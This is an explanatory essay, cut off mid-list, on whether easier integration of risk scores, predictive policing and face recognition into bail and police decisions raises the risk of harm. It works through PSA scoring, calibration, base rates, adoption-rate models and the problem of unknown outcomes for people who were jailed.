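# Deploying machine learning in bail and policing: does ease of integration raise the risk of harm?

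## How a statistical score enters a bail or policing decision

A risk assessment tool is a formula that turns facts about a person into a score for the chance of a future event, such as a missed court date or a new arrest. Many US courts consult one when deciding whether an accused person waits for trial at home or in jail. Police forces use related techniques to forecast where crime will occur and to identify people on video, and some officers now ask general-purpose chatbots questions. Integration means connecting any of these tools to an agency's records, staff and decisions so that somebody acts on the output. Integration has become much easier, and people who study courts and policing disagree about whether that raises the risk of harm.

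### One bail hearing

In Dane County, Wisconsin, people jailed on a felony charge, or on a lesser charge for which they cannot pay the standard bail, wait about 48 hours to see a judicial officer called a commissioner. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, describe the hearing, drawing partly on observations from a seat beside the commissioner. A prosecutor discusses the charge and criminal record, and a public defender discusses the accused's home, family and work. The accused ordinarily does not address the court. Each case takes three to seven minutes, and the commissioner sees 20 to 40 people in an afternoon session.

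Judges at such hearings usually have three options, according to The Practice's *Judging from Empirical Research* (2017): release without payment, release on bail, or jail until a later decision. They weigh the chance that the person will miss court against the chance of a new crime. In Dane County, nobody uses the legal process for holding someone without bail because it is so burdensome. The commissioner instead orders either a signature bond, which costs nothing up front, or a cash bond, which the accused must pay before leaving.

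A defendant who cannot pay cash bail stays in jail, presumed innocent and unable to work, possibly until the case ends. A judge can review the amount, but in practice judges did so once per case, or two or three times at most. Wisconsin's speedy-trial rules can force the court to drop the cash requirement, but only after 60 days for a misdemeanor or, for a felony, 90 days from the defendant's request.

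### The Public Safety Assessment, point by point

Since 2017 the Dane County commissioner has also had a printout from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used bail tool. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy now called Arnold Ventures, paid for its development, which ended in 2013. Researchers built it on 750,000 past cases and checked it on another 500,000. It uses nine inputs, all about age or criminal record, and gives three outputs: separate scores from 1 to 6 for missing court and for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest.

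Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the organisation that helps courts adopt the tool, published the tool's point values in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). In a hypothetical case, a 30-year-old man is in jail on a shoplifting charge. He has another charge pending, one old misdemeanor conviction that brought no jail sentence, and one missed hearing last year.

| Input | His record | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
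|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 30 | not used | 0 | 0* |
| Current charge violent | No | not used | not used | 0 |
| Another charge pending | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | 1** | 1 | 1** |
| Prior felony conviction | No | ** | 0 | ** |
| Prior violent conviction | None | not used | 0 | 0 |
| Missed hearing, past two years | One | 2 | 1 | not used |
| Missed hearing, older | None | 0 | not used | not used |
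| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | not used | 0 | not used |
| Total points | | 4 of 7 | 5 of 13 | 2 of 7 |
| Reported result | | Score 4 | Score 4 | No flag |

\* Age adds a point here only for people aged 20 or younger with a violent charge.
\*\* A conviction of either kind adds this point only once.

The scoring is the same everywhere, but each county or city writes its own grid, called a decision-making framework or release conditions matrix, that gives a recommendation for each pair of scores. The grid of Tuolumne County (2024), California, puts this man, with his two fours, at Level 2 of 4, which means court reminders and a monthly check for new charges. Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)* puts him at Level 2 of 3, which requires him to check in at least twice a month. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment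 Model* puts him at Level IV of V, with intensive supervision. Dane County's framework also recommended cash amounts, with a top band above $2,500.

A violent charge would have given him two more points in the last column and triggered the flag. New Orleans adds a level when the flag is triggered, which would have sent him to a detention hearing. Each place draws up its own list of violent offences. The Dane County commissioner distrusted his county's list because it included offences defined by words such as "shove" and, as he understood it, omitted firing a gun into a building. When prosecutors had not yet filed charges, the hearing relied on the charge the police had recommended.

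Two full-time assessors in Dane County produced the scores. Each morning they took the list of new arrests from the jail, searched state, federal and out-of-state databases, typed the answers into a program and printed copies for the hearing. The lawyers usually saw their copies minutes before it began. The commissioner could disagree with the recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that this happened in about a quarter of the cases it analysed that had a printout. Commissioners rarely if ever specified a level of supervision after release, and in cases with a printout the pretrial office then applied the framework's level automatically, with hardly any human judgment involved.

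This arithmetic doesn't need a powerful computer. The weights seem to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how much each fact raises the odds of an outcome, and are then rounded to whole numbers. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reports that most deployed court tools are of this older kind. Machine learning, in which a computer fits many candidate formulas to past data and keeps the one with the smallest error, is rare in courts. The only working example Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify belongs to Pennsylvania's parole board. They suggest that machine learning adds little when the inputs are a few plain facts, such as age and prior convictions, and that its opacity may also deter courts.

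### Three police uses

Police tools are more varied. Crime forecasting programs such as PredPol and HunchLab estimate where crime is most likely, and commanders send patrols accordingly. Some forecasts rank people instead of places. Face recognition software compares a face, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs and returns the closest matches as possible suspects. An officer can also ask a general-purpose chatbot, which has no built-in police function, to draft a report, summarise a file or answer a question about a case. It replies in fluent text, usually without a score that anyone could check against later events.

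### How to tell whether a prediction is any good

The *target* is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, and it may differ from what the decision maker cares about. For new crime, the PSA's target is an arrest or citation before trial, which includes some people who did nothing and misses every offence that leads to neither. In an example from the Brookings Institution's *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice*, a model trained on marijuana possession convictions would wrongly rate Black Americans as more likely than white Americans to use the drug, because courts have convicted Black Americans more often even though both groups use it at roughly equal rates.

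The *base rate* is the share of a population in which the event happens. If police rearrest 200 of every 1,000 released people before trial, the base rate is 20%. When the base rate is low, accuracy alone is a poor measure of a model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that where fewer than 5 people in 100 reoffend, a model that never predicts an offence is right more than 95% of the time.

A *threshold* is the score above which a court or police force flags a person, place or image. A threshold of 3 on the new-arrest score would flag the invented shoplifter, but a threshold of 4 would not. Choosing the threshold is a value judgment. A lower one flags more of the people who would go on to offend, but it also produces more *false positives*, which are flags for events that never happen or matches to the wrong person's face. Tuolumne County publishes success rates from the places where researchers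 developed and validated the PSA. By those figures, 68 of every 100 people with a new-arrest score of 4 avoid a new arrest, so flagging all 100 would produce 68 false positives. Flagging 100 people with the top score would still produce 47.

*Calibration* is how closely the predicted risk matches how often the event occurs among people given that prediction. If a model gives 100 people a 10% risk, about ten of them should have the event. Tuolumne uses borrowed figures, while Boone County reports a local validation. Among people with the top new-arrest score, 47% stay arrest-free on the borrowed figures and 70% on Boone's. A Boone judge who relied on the borrowed figures would overestimate the risk of a new arrest at every score and slightly underestimate the risk of missed court at scores of 4 and above.

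Boone's percentages still fall steadily as the scores rise, so the tool ranks people there in roughly the right order. *AUC* measures that ordering as the chance that a model ranks a random person who had the outcome above a random person who did not. An AUC of 0.70 means the model ranks about seven in ten such pairs correctly, while guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Six pretrial tools, including the PSA, scored between 0.64 and 0.73 in a systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite. They add that very few validation studies report calibration. This matters because a county deciding whom to supervise needs to know how often people with a given score actually fail, which AUC does not measure.

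### What integration takes, and what has made it cheaper

Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Implementing the PSA* calls adoption "a large undertaking". The work falls under five headings.

- Data connection: staff or software must get criminal histories and missed court dates out of the systems that hold them.
- Purchase: an agency buys a tool, builds one or takes a free one, and pays the people who run it. An Arnold Ventures grant covered one and a half assessor posts in Dane County at the start, and the county has since paid to keep two.
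- Permission: a county accepts Arnold Ventures' terms of use, and judges, prosecutors and defenders have to tolerate the result.
- Training: one of the PSA's original developers led a team that visited Dane County to teach officials the system and audit their early work.
- Testing: someone checks that the software adds up correctly and, as a separate matter, that the scores predict anything in that place.

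A county that builds its own PSA software must run 200 test scenarios to check the arithmetic before using it, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment*. Local validation, which means testing the tool on the population and records of the place that will use it, is only a "best practice" in the same organization's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022), and a county that cannot do it beforehand may do it after a year of use. Automated scoring, by contrast, is a core requirement, and the rules forbid calculation by hand.

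The cost has fallen for several reasons, the most important probably being that the inputs are already on file. The PSA's developers set out to avoid interviews with defendants, which are expensive and legally risky, so an assessor can score a person without meeting them. Some software fills in the answers directly from court records, which saves time, but errors from a faulty connection carry into the score. If a court had dismissed the invented man's pending charge but the feed still listed it, his new-arrest score would be 4 instead of 2, and New Orleans would place him at Level IV instead of Level II.

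Counties with no suitable computer system can download Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Scoring App* for free; it calculates the scores and prints the report. Elsewhere, the tool is added to programs that a court already runs. TechShare's *Public Safety Assessment* works inside the company's existing software for Texas magistrates, and eCourtDate sells a risk module that draws charges and history from a court's case system. The eCourtDate module also includes the vendor's own predictive score, which automatically sets the intensity of supervision. A court that buys the module to run the PSA therefore also gets a second, less familiar score.

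Default settings also save work. A county new to the PSA does not know how often its own defendants with each score succeed on pretrial release, so the templates in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* include the rates from the development and validation sites. The guide tells counties to analyse their own results later. Tuolumne County adopted the tool in 2020, and the matrix it posted in 2024 still used those sites' rates, to be replaced when local data became available.

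Language models, the technology behind chatbots, remove most of the remaining steps. An officer with a web browser can ask one a question in ordinary English, and the department does not have to connect any data, buy anything or train anyone. The officer does not need permission either, unless the department has a rule against using them.

### Did the PSA spread because it was easy?

Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use the PSA statewide, and Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research lists nearly 150 more counties and cities. Officials advertise its convenience. The Montana Judicial Branch calls it cost-effective and notes that it requires no interview with the defendant. *Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, a profile by the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, reports that jurisdictions pay nothing for the tool and that the foundation funds technical help.

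That makes price and the lack of an interview likely reasons for the spread, but it does not show how much they mattered. Another reason was that judges had told the foundation they lacked the information to make release decisions well. State-level decisions may also matter, since the list shows 13 New Mexico counties adopting the tool in 2025, which looks more like a coordinated rollout than 13 separate choices. Counties also need people to run the tool, even though it is free. Grodensky, Comfort and colleagues (2025), in *Jurisdictional resource factors influencing adoption and implementation of the public safety assessment*, interviewed legal and community figures in seven counties and found that places with an existing pretrial service were generally more likely to adopt the PSA and met fewer obstacles when they did.

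Even so, the tool has reached places that could hardly have built one. Harding County, New Mexico, one of the 13, has 657 residents. A county that small would need many years to collect enough arrests to test the scores on local people.

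## The argument that easy integration raises harm, and the case against it

Critics of easy integration worry about places like Harding County, which can adopt a tool long before anyone can test it there. No single critic sets out the whole argument in one place. Read together, they make four claims:

- Connecting a model to an agency's decisions has become cheaper than checking it.
- Checking used to come with the specialist work of integration, and an agency can now skip it.
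- The harm falls on people who have no say in the purchase.
- A single flaw repeats in every place that uses the tool.

If the claims hold, easy integration will put more bad tools into use, but also more good ones, so the claims alone do not settle whether agencies should face more obstacles.

### Why checking has stayed expensive

Finding out whether a tool works still takes data, time and skill. In *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), two economists who helped build a bail tool for New York City, explain that a tool's accuracy and fairness depend on a few design choices that buyers cannot easily see from outside. They call algorithms fragile because a bad choice can be disastrous.

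A sentencing judge weighs remorse, blame and personal circumstances as well as the chance of a new offence, so a tool that predicts only rearrest leaves out much of the decision. It could predict rearrest more accurately than judges and still lead to worse sentences, an error that Ludwig and Mullainathan call omitted payoff bias. Prediction suits bail decisions better because the judge's aims there are narrower.

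Missing data is a harder problem. Suppose a tool recommends release for a woman whom a judge jailed last year. Nobody knows what she would have done if released, so we can't tell whether the recommendation is right. This problem is called *decision dependency* because earlier decisions shaped the outcomes on record. An analyst can't safely assume she would have acted like released people with similar files, since the judge may have noticed something in court that the files lack.

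Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a way around this for places where cases reach judges more or less at random. The analyst starts with the people whom lenient judges released, all of whom have recorded outcomes. The model then selects the riskiest of them for jail until the jailing rate matches that of strict judges. If the remaining people commit less crime than those the strict judges released, the model's selections were better than the judges'. Exercises of this kind confirm that algorithms can predict risk much more accurately than judges. The method needs several judges and many cases, so it can't be used in a county with one judge.

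The market does little to fill the gap, because vendors know more about their products than agencies do and few tools are properly evaluated before use. US regulators require trials for new medicines, but no similar requirement covered algorithms when Ludwig and Mullainathan wrote. In their view, builders leave the technical problems unsolved because nobody has required them to solve them.

The more recent *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar situation, in which many jurisdictions lack the data or staff to train a model and so take a public one or buy from a vendor. The developer usually had a different population in mind, so the buyer can't rely on the vendor's performance figures. The same shortages that make a ready-made tool most useful to these agencies often leave them least able to test it.

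### The specialists who drop out

Computer scientists learn to value code that works anywhere. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) warns that this habit can lead to a "portability trap", in which people reuse a tool from one social setting without seeing that it may mislead or do harm in another. Standard machine-learning software sorts problems by their mathematical form, so predicting reoffending looks like the same task as predicting loan default. Selbst and colleagues add that systems may not transfer well even between two courts, because local ideas of fairness differ. Counties that use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) already respond differently to the same scores.

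Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, connect the trap to ease of integration. They discuss transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which now handles text, images and much else with little adjustment. A developer would normally want help from people with *domain expertise*, meaning knowledge of the field where the model will work, who know which data to use and can recognise a wrong answer. When a model seems to work everywhere, developers are tempted to leave these experts out, often to save money. Fishman and Hancox-Li describe this as a loss of *friction*, meaning a step that slows the use of a model or places conditions on it. For example, an engineer who can plug an image model straight into a language task has less reason to consult a linguist.

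That argument about neural networks is conceptual and includes no data on how often engineers don't consult the experts. It applies better to a police officer using a chatbot than to a simple score such as the PSA.

Skipping the check feels safe if everyone assumes the product works. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, find this assumption in company marketing, ethics guidelines and even the work of AI's critics. They also find it in campaigns to "democratize" AI by giving non-specialists the means to build it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, such campaigns helped produce many medical tools, which later reviews found unsuitable for clinical use.

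The police example concerns Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union used the default setting to compare members of Congress with a database of mugshots, and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%. But it had promoted the service with thresholds of 80% or 85%, its advice to raise them was in manuals that users did not read, and at least one police client said it had not known about the change. The default setting replaced a decision that a specialist should have made.

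This part of the argument is weakest on history, because specialist work did not always include a check for problems. New York City used a bail tool from 2003 that showed signs of miscalibration by race, and did not replace it until 2019. Idaho built its own formula for disability benefits in 2011, discarded two-thirds of the records because of errors, and used the formula anyway. A slow integration that relies on experts gives people a chance to notice problems, but these writers offer little evidence about whether people took that chance more often in the past.

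### Who bears the harm, and how far it spreads

An accused person at a seven-minute bail hearing did not choose the tool and can only "respond, appeal, or contest", as Liu and colleagues put it. People in that position far outnumber the officials who make decisions about them. Appeals may not help them much. In Idaho, the people reviewing appeals against the benefits formula felt they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question its results.

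Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, describes a similar split in hiring. Employers buy automated screening tools without good evidence that the tools predict job performance, possibly because they don't much care whether they do. Interviews work poorly too, and the software saves money. The applicants who have to perform for these tools are mostly seeking low-paid work in shops and call centres, and the engineers who build the tools are rarely screened by them.

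Courts and police do feel the effects of some mistakes. If a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, the public may well hear about it, but nobody can identify the error when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well. A court that responds only to visible failures would therefore have more reason to fix a tool that underestimates risk than one that overestimates it.

A shared tool also makes the same mistakes wherever it is used. Fishman and Hancox-Li draw on an argument by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman that an arbitrary decision does more damage when the same model makes it repeatedly. An applicant rejected under one employer's arbitrary rule misses out on one job, but can be shut out of work altogether if every employer's software applies that rule.

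The best-documented case comes from medicine. In 2017 the health software company Epic released a plug-and-play tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and said its AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. A 2021 study measured an AUC of 0.63, and Liu and colleagues report that the tool missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients. Epic then stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version. Wide use spread the flaw, but it also meant one good study could lead to a fix at many hospitals. Fishman and Hancox-Li say that publishing models could bring a similar benefit, because many people could then inspect the same code.

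### Seven flaws, only some of them due to ease

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest critique of these tools. They use "predictive optimization" to mean using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight closely, including COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts use to predict rearrest. They identified seven recurring flaws and found at least partial evidence of each one in all eight examples.

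| Flaw | What goes wrong | An example Wang and colleagues give |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction is not intervention | An accurate forecast leads to a bad decision | Setting higher bail because of predicted reoffending can itself make reoffending more likely |
| Target mismatch | The recorded outcome is a poor stand-in for the real goal | A health tool used past costs to measure medical need |
| Distribution shift | Local people differ from those in the training data | Some places using the PSA have less than a tenth of the violent reoffending in its training data |
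| Limits to prediction | Nobody can forecast some life events well | Epic's sepsis tool |
| Unequal performance | Adjusting the model does not remove unfairness between groups | Oregon dropped a child-welfare tool after criticism of racial bias in a similar one |
| Little chance to contest | People cannot challenge errors, and a proper appeals process uses up the savings | A Dutch model wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud |
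| Gaming | People change their behaviour to suit the score | A proposed kidney-transplant score gave patients less reason to protect their kidneys |

Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to justify such a tool before anyone uses it. Their list only partly supports the case against easy integration. Distribution shift gets worse when a county imports a tool, and contesting a score is harder when a vendor holds the details. But a county that spent years building its own model could still choose a bad target, and people's lives would be no easier to predict.

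The critique also does not cover much of what police use. Wang and colleagues leave out programs such as PredPol, which forecast places and do not decide about individuals, and face recognition does not predict the future. The critique may not even fit COMPAS, which Ludwig and Mullainathan say isn't really machine learning and seems to rest largely on human judgment.

### A worked example

A made-up example helps separate the effect of easy access from the effect of not checking. Suppose ten agencies each build a tool and check it, and 1 in 10 of the checked tools is harmful. Then a ready-made version arrives and 60 agencies buy it. Twenty of them check it, and 1 in 10 of their tools is harmful, as before. The other 40 don't check it, and 4 in 10 of theirs are harmful.

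| | Agencies | Harmful | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: build and check | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| After: buy and check | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| After: buy without checking | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| After: total | 60 | 18 | 42 |

The harmful share has risen from 10% to 30%, as critics would expect, but there are also 33 more sound tools. Suppose each sound tool prevents one unit of harm and each harmful tool causes *h* units. The net benefit was 9 − *h* before and is 42 − 18*h* now. It has increased if 17*h* is less than 33, so easy access is still better overall if a harmful tool causes less than about 1.9 times the harm that a sound one prevents.

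The 40 unchecked tools alone have a net benefit of 24 − 16*h*, which is positive only if *h* is below 1.5. Above that, requiring every buyer to check would help even if all 40 agencies went without a tool instead. If they all complied, there would be 54 sound tools and 6 harmful ones, which is better than the unregulated result for any *h*. The rule does not need to restore the old cost of building a tool from scratch.

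The result depends heavily on the failure rate of unchecked tools, which is a guess. The break-even for *h* rises to about 4.6 if the rate is 2 in 10 and falls to 1 if it is 6 in 10. If all 40 unchecked agencies bought the same product, and it either worked everywhere or failed everywhere, the expected number of harmful tools would still be 16, but the actual number would be either 40 or 0.

Some critics would refuse to make this calculation because it weighs the jailing of one person wrongly against the prevention of a crime against someone else. Narayanan also points to a long-standing objection that jailing people for what they might do is unjust however accurate the forecast, which applies whatever the value of *h*.

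### What delay preserves

Those who favour wider use first point to judges' poor record without good tools, which Ludwig and Mullainathan describe in a review of decades of research. In the late 1970s, judges in Essex County, New Jersey, estimated how likely each of 960 defendants was to reoffend. Their estimates had a correlation of about 0.2 with what the defendants did over the next 20 years, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

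Judges also disagree with one another. In New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges had a release rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the least lenient fifth. Irrelevant events also affect judges' decisions. Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team lost a game it was expected to win, and the effect was larger among judges who had studied there.

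Among defendants with similar chances of release, police rearrested Black defendants less often than white ones, which suggests that judges required Black defendants to be lower-risk before releasing them. A later study attributed about two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates to discrimination. These patterns will continue until a better method is in place, and the people they hurt have no more say than people who face a bad algorithm.

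Ludwig and Mullainathan offer New York City's new tool, introduced in November 2019, as proof that a better method exists. The old tool recommended release for 32% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants. The new one recommends it for 83.9% and 83.5%, and is calibrated by race. Part of the rise reflects the city's choice of threshold, and a three-point gap in favour of white defendants reappeared after judges made their own decisions. The tool is good evidence for careful construction, but the researchers built it for this one city, so it provides little evidence about tools that a county buys ready-made.

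An auditor with access to an algorithm can also run thousands of cases through it and adjust it, while discrimination by people is hard to detect and harder to correct. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *AI to Advance Criminal Justice Reform*, adds that many reforms in New York City have stalled partly because they require overworked staff to examine cases more closely. Hiring enough people would cost too much, and he thinks technology can help. Being able to copy a tool cheaply matters most where money is short. Liu and colleagues cite Ludwig and others, who argue that such tools can bring an infinite return on public money, meaning that they pay for themselves, partly because one place can reuse what another has built.

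All this makes a strong case against rejecting algorithms in general, but a weaker defence of any particular product. Ludwig and Mullainathan themselves report that many tools in use are no more accurate than people or have no effect on outcomes, and that in some places decisions returned to their old pattern within a few years. The failings of judges justify a tool only if it improves on those judges in practice.

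Others doubt that agencies are rushing. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, another co-author of *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that AI spreads slowly wherever the stakes are high. Machine learning is rare in courts, which fits that view, but simple scores have spread much further. According to Liu and colleagues, more than 60% of Americans live in places that use a risk assessment tool. Chatbots can also come into use without going through the purchasing process.

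### How fast should adoption be?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models the choice between adopting a new technology quickly and waiting. The paper is about AI in general, but its logic also applies to bail and policing. In the model, each sector of the economy can switch to a technology that may later prove disastrous, and if it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back. The longer no disaster occurs, the less likely one seems. A sector should switch only when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance of disaster striking now multiplied by the chance of being unable to switch back and by the damage that would result.

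It is therefore best to adopt the technology gradually, and faster as confidence grows. Private firms move faster than this because they bear only part of the damage. Where regulators cannot set a separate tax for each sector, it may help to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about harms by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that harms show up only when people use the technology, and he often reaches the opposite conclusion. For example, a tool might bring a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but have a 40% chance of being harmful, in which case it also causes damage of 3 in each period. Using it everywhere in the first period loses 0.2 on average (1 − 0.4 × 3), but it also reveals whether the tool is harmful,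 so users can drop it if it is. The 60% chance of gaining another 1 in the second period is worth 0.54 today if later gains count for 90% of present ones (0.6 × 1 × 0.9). The total is +0.34, so adopting at once is better than waiting.

If users can't withdraw the tool, the loss carries into the second period and the total becomes −0.38, so they should not start using it. With a 35% chance of harm, the best plan in Gans's model is to roll the tool out to a little under half of its possible uses.

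Bail doesn't fully fit either case, because a county can cancel a contract but cannot give back a month in jail. Gans also assumes that using a tool reveals its harms, but when a tool wrongly sends people to jail, using it often doesn't reveal the mistake. Someone in jail commits no crimes outside, so the decision looks like a success. A county that treated the absence of visible harm as evidence that the tool worked would grow more confident in it while it was jailing the wrong people.

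Unlike the economies in these models, courts have records of many old cases, so an agency can test a tool's predictions before the tool affects anyone. Decision dependency does leave gaps in those records. The agency has to use the tool to learn how judges respond, but a small trial is enough.

Koh and Sanguanmoo, in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), consider regulators who do not know what an industry will learn, or whether it will learn anything. The approach with the best worst-case result is a fixed tax on risky development and a hard limit on how much firms may experiment. A bail tool, for example, might be limited to a few courtrooms until local results come in.

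## What mathematics and simulation show

A model that tested well in one place can fail in another even when its code has no errors. The event it predicts may be much rarer there, judges' earlier decisions may have distorted the records, or the model's own output may start to distort them. Short calculations show how each of these failures happens, but not how often it happens.

### When the event is rarer

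Suppose a tool flags half of the released people who will commit a violent crime, and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Its value depends heavily on the base rate.

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will commit a violent crime | 100 | 10 |
| Correct flags | 50 | 5 |
| False positives | 90 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 36% | 5% |

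If the tool catches a share *s* of the true cases and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, and the base rate is *b*, then the share of flags that are correct is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). The tool ranks people equally well in both places, so a vendor could truthfully advertise the same AUC in either. But a judge who moved from the first place to the second and still read a flag as a one-in-three chance of violence would overestimate the risk about sevenfold.

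Something similar may have happened in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago and adopted the PSA in 2015. According to The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray*, 7% of the people flagged for violence in the tool's development data were arrested for a new violent crime before trial. In Cook County, fewer than 1% of the flagged people whom judges released faced a new violent charge between October 2017 and December 2018, compared with about 0.5% of those without the flag. Of the people with the top score for new crime, 24% faced a new charge, compared with 55% in the development data.

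This article is the source of the tenfold gap in violent reoffending that Wang and colleagues report, but it supports a narrower claim because it compares rates only for flagged people in one county. The Appeal also calls the difference more than tenfold, but a fall from 7% to under 1% shows only that it is more than sevenfold.

Rates elsewhere are both lower and higher. In Kentucky, 3% of flagged people were arrested again for a violent offense, while in New Jersey the rate in the highest risk category was 14%. Wang and colleagues conclude that such mismatches lead to too much detention. That is plausible for Cook County, where nearly all high-risk defendants went to jail unless they could pay bail averaging about $6,000. The figures do not show how many of these defendants would have been released if judges had known the local rates.

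A county can correct the percentages without changing the tool by calculating how often its own released defendants with each score fail. A large error in the percentages shows up quickly. If flagged defendants had a 7% risk of violent arrest, the chance that 42 of them would be released with no such arrest is less than 5%. Showing that the risk is below 1% takes about 300 flagged defendants released in a row without a violent arrest, and a county as small as Harding would probably need decades to reach that number.

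The fix also goes out of date. Text-message reminders can cut missed hearings by as much as 25%, so a tool built on older data overestimates the risk of a missed hearing in a county that has just introduced reminders. Logan Koepke, a policy analyst quoted by The Appeal, calls such estimates "zombie predictions".

Cook County's low rates may also reflect which defendants its judges released. More than half of its high-risk defendants stayed in jail until their cases ended, and if judges kept the most dangerous ones, those released would be less dangerous than the flagged group as a whole. A spokesman for New Jersey's courts likewise suggested that release rates explain part of the variation. New Jersey releases 96% of defendants, Cook County 84% and Kentucky 69%. Release rates can't be the full explanation, since Cook County releases more people than Kentucky but reports less violence among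 those it flags.

### What jailed people would have done

Suppose a model predicts missed hearings from *X*, the facts in a defendant's file. The recorded outcome *Y* is 1 if the defendant missed a hearing and 0 otherwise, and *Y*(0) is the outcome that would follow if the judge released the defendant. The recorded risk, E[*Y* | *X*], is the share of defendants with those facts whose records show a missed hearing. The risk if released, E[*Y*(0) | *X*], is the share who would miss a hearing if the judge released them all. A judge deciding on bail needs to know the risk if released, but a model trained on ordinary court records learns the recorded risk.

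The ten invented defendants below have identical files.

| Defendant | Judge's decision | Would miss court if released | Record shows a missed hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Released | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Released | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Released | No | No |
| 4 | Released | No | No |
| 5 | Jailed | Yes | No |
| 6 | Jailed | Yes | No |
| 7 | Jailed | Yes | No |
| 8 | Jailed | No | No |
| 9 | Jailed | No | No |
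| 10 | Jailed | No | No |
| Total | 4 released | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The recorded risk is 20% and the risk if released is 50%. In a neighbouring county that released everyone, the recorded risk for the same ten people would be 50%. Recorded risk depends on the past decisions of local judges, which is why Liu and colleagues describe it as brittle when a tool moves between jurisdictions.

The usual correction is to look only at released people with the same facts. Here 2 of the 4 missed court, which gives the right answer of 50%. In symbols, E[*Y*(0) | *X*] = E[*Y* | *X*, released]. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, set out the assumptions it needs:

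- A released person's record shows what release leads to, and the decision about one person does not change another's outcome.
- Everyone had some chance of release.
- The file contains everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome.

No data can confirm the last of these. Suppose the judge noticed something in court that was not in the files, and so jailed defendant 2 and released defendant 8. Only 1 of the 4 released people would then miss court. The corrected estimate would be 25%, although the true figure would still be 50%.

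Real files differ, so an analyst needs one model to estimate each person's risk if released and another to estimate their chance of release. Coston and colleagues combine the two in a "doubly robust" estimate. It starts with everyone's predicted risk, then adds a correction for each released person, which is the prediction error (the actual outcome minus the predicted risk) divided by that person's chance of release. The division lets released people also represent similar people in jail.

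Suppose the first model wrongly gives all ten defendants in the table a risk of 30%, while the second correctly gives them a 40% chance of release. The two who missed court count as 0.3 + 0.7/0.4 = 2.05 each, the two who appeared as 0.3 − 0.3/0.4 = −0.45 each, and the six in jail as 0.3 each. The total is 5, so the estimated risk is 50%, which is correct even though the first model is wrong. The method also works if only the first model is right, but it does not help when the judge acted on something missing from the files.

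Which of two models looks better can depend on the test used. In artificial data where the true answers were known, Coston and colleagues found that a model of recorded risk scored better on the ordinary test, but a model of risk without intervention scored better against the true outcomes. They then compared the models on more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the decision is whether to investigate a family. At the county's existing rate of investigation, the recorded-risk model would have screened out nearly half of the cases in which social workers later removed the child from home, compared with 27% for the other model. Investigations had prevented some later calls to the hotline, so the recorded-risk model classified many of the most serious cases as safe.

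Bail records have the same defect. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, studied 90,732 Pennsylvania cases, in which only 0.01% of defendants denied bail have a missed hearing on record. They trained three kinds of model with five ways of handling the unknown outcomes:

- keep the record as it stands, as though jailed people would have appeared;
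- assume that every jailed person would have missed court;
- drop the jailed people;
- drop them, but give more weight to released people who resemble them;
- copy the outcomes of the most similar released people.

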